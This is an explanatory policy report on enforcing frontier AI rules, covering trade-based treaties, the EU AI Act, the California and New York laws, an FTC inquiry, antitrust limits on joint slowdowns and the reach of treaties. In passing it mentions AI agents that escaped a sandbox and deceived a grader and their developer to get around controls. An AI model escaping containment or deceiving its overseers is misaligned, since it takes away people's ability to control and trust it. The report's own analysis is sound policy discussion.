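The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has been enforced successfully. Its members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. A fund pays poorer members to switch to substitutes. When Russia admitted in the 1990s that it would miss a deadline, the other members restricted its exports, and donors paid to close the factories that made the chemicals. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again.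 Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

Trade penalties worked under the Montreal Protocol partly because industry had developed substitutes, so countries gained little by keeping the old chemicals, and other countries could detect the emissions with their own instruments. Frontier models have no substitute, and a training run emits nothing that other countries could recognise from across the border. An AI agreement could still copy the trade rule by letting members buy advanced chips and refusing them to outsiders. That would give most countries a good reason to join. It would put less pressure on China, which is building its own chips, and none on the United States, whose companies design the best ones.

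### What regulators can compel

Against companies, governments can use ordinary law.

| Rule | What it can compel | From when | Use against frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Information, corrections, withdrawal from the EU market; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | No fine apparent by early December |
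| California's frontier AI law | Published safety frameworks and incident reports; up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No penalty apparent by early December |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Documents and testimony; later, possibly orders against unfair or deceptive conduct | Confirmed in September 2026 | Inquiry open, no resulting case apparent |
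| White House accord | Nothing | Signed in September 2026 | Voluntary |

Whether a fine deters a company depends heavily on its size. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue saves $20 million by skipping a safeguard, and keeps the saving even if a regulator fines it. The largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, so skipping the safeguard would be unprofitable if the chance of paying it exceeded about 1.3%. A single Californian fine of $1 million would be too small to outweigh the saving even if the company were certain to pay it. The state laws therefore rely more on publicity, fines for repeated violations and a company's wish to stay on good terms with regulators.

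They may also miss the incidents that started this debate. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report because the July agents were trying to fool a grader.

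The European rules have a different gap, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. It may therefore not cover the research model behind most of the July attack. The Commission would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was on sale in Europe. Other AI laws deal with separate problems. For example, an Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers, so it would not apply to a sandbox escape.

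The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A company that expects a court to strike down a law, or Congress to override it, has less reason to spend money complying.

On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters the inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency can demand internal records, so it is one of the few bodies that can check a company's account of an escape without the company's consent. Its power to punish is weaker, because for a first violation it can usually only order the company to stop. It can seek large fines if the company breaks that order.

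The FTC might also give the White House accord some force. The six companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord itself. However, a company that falsely tells the public it has an outside auditor may be deceiving customers, which the FTC can act against. If its shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's now do, it may be deceiving investors too. Such enforcement would punish only false statements about compliance, so a company could still drop its promises openly.

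### Antitrust law and private agreements to slow down

A company can delay its own model, but it may be breaking the law if it agrees with competitors that they will all wait. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements among rivals to limit what they sell are among the clearest violations. Companies can be fined $100 million or more, individuals can be imprisoned for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

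Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 a society of professional engineers told the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that competitors may not justify such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Leading AI companies that agreed on a 90-day wait because racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument.

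European law also covers agreements to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. A regulator might be more lenient with AI companies, which would say they were holding back something dangerous rather than something that would have protected the public. Few lawyers would advise a client to rely on that.

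Some forms of cooperation are much safer. Companies may jointly lobby for a law that slows all of them, as the employees' letter in effect invited them to do. They can usually share information about security flaws, and can develop common test methods if each company still decides when to release its own models. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators is less risky than a shared release date would be, because it doesn't limit what either company makes.

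Encouragement from officials is not enough to protect a stronger agreement from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that informal approval by government employees gave no immunity, so signing an agreement at the White House does not make a joint slowdown legal. Congress could exempt the agreement, or make it unnecessary by requiring everyone to wait. The president could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors to meet a threat to national defence and gives those who follow the approved terms an antitrust defence. The government used it in 2020 for medical supplies. Using it to slow an industry down would be new, and Trump has shown no interest in doing so.

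### How far national rules and treaties reach

National rules can bind companies sooner than a treaty can. California's law took effect about three months after the governor signed it. The INF Treaty took six years to negotiate, and the Montreal Protocol, which was quick for a treaty, came into force 16 months after countries adopted it. A treaty at either pace would take longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's botnet forecast.

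Governments have little power to enforce their AI rules abroad. California can fine a developer that does business there, and the EU can bar a model from its market, but neither can inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou. China regulates its own developers, but its 2023 rules on generative AI also exempt companies that don't offer a service to the public. A model used only for internal research could therefore escape the main AI rules in both Europe and China. The incident channel does not fill that gap, because it doesn't require either government to inspect anyone.

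Enforcement is even harder for open-weight models. A regulator can order the developer and hosting sites to take a model down, but people will still have the copies they already downloaded. A treaty would help with future models if every country with a capable developer joined, because a company could not then move abroad to publish. But it would be no more effective than national law against private copies of existing models.

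Treaties reach further, but no court can force a great power to obey one. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China ignored the ruling. In a dispute over a training run, either country could ignore a ruling and veto a resolution calling on it to comply.

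Smaller countries have less choice. Malaysia and Brazil depend on foreign chips for their data centres, so a threat to cut off supplies is serious. A treaty backed by both great powers could probably stop a developer from moving its training to such a country. The United States already attempts part of this without China's help through its November licensing rule, but the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, including the developers whose agents escaped.
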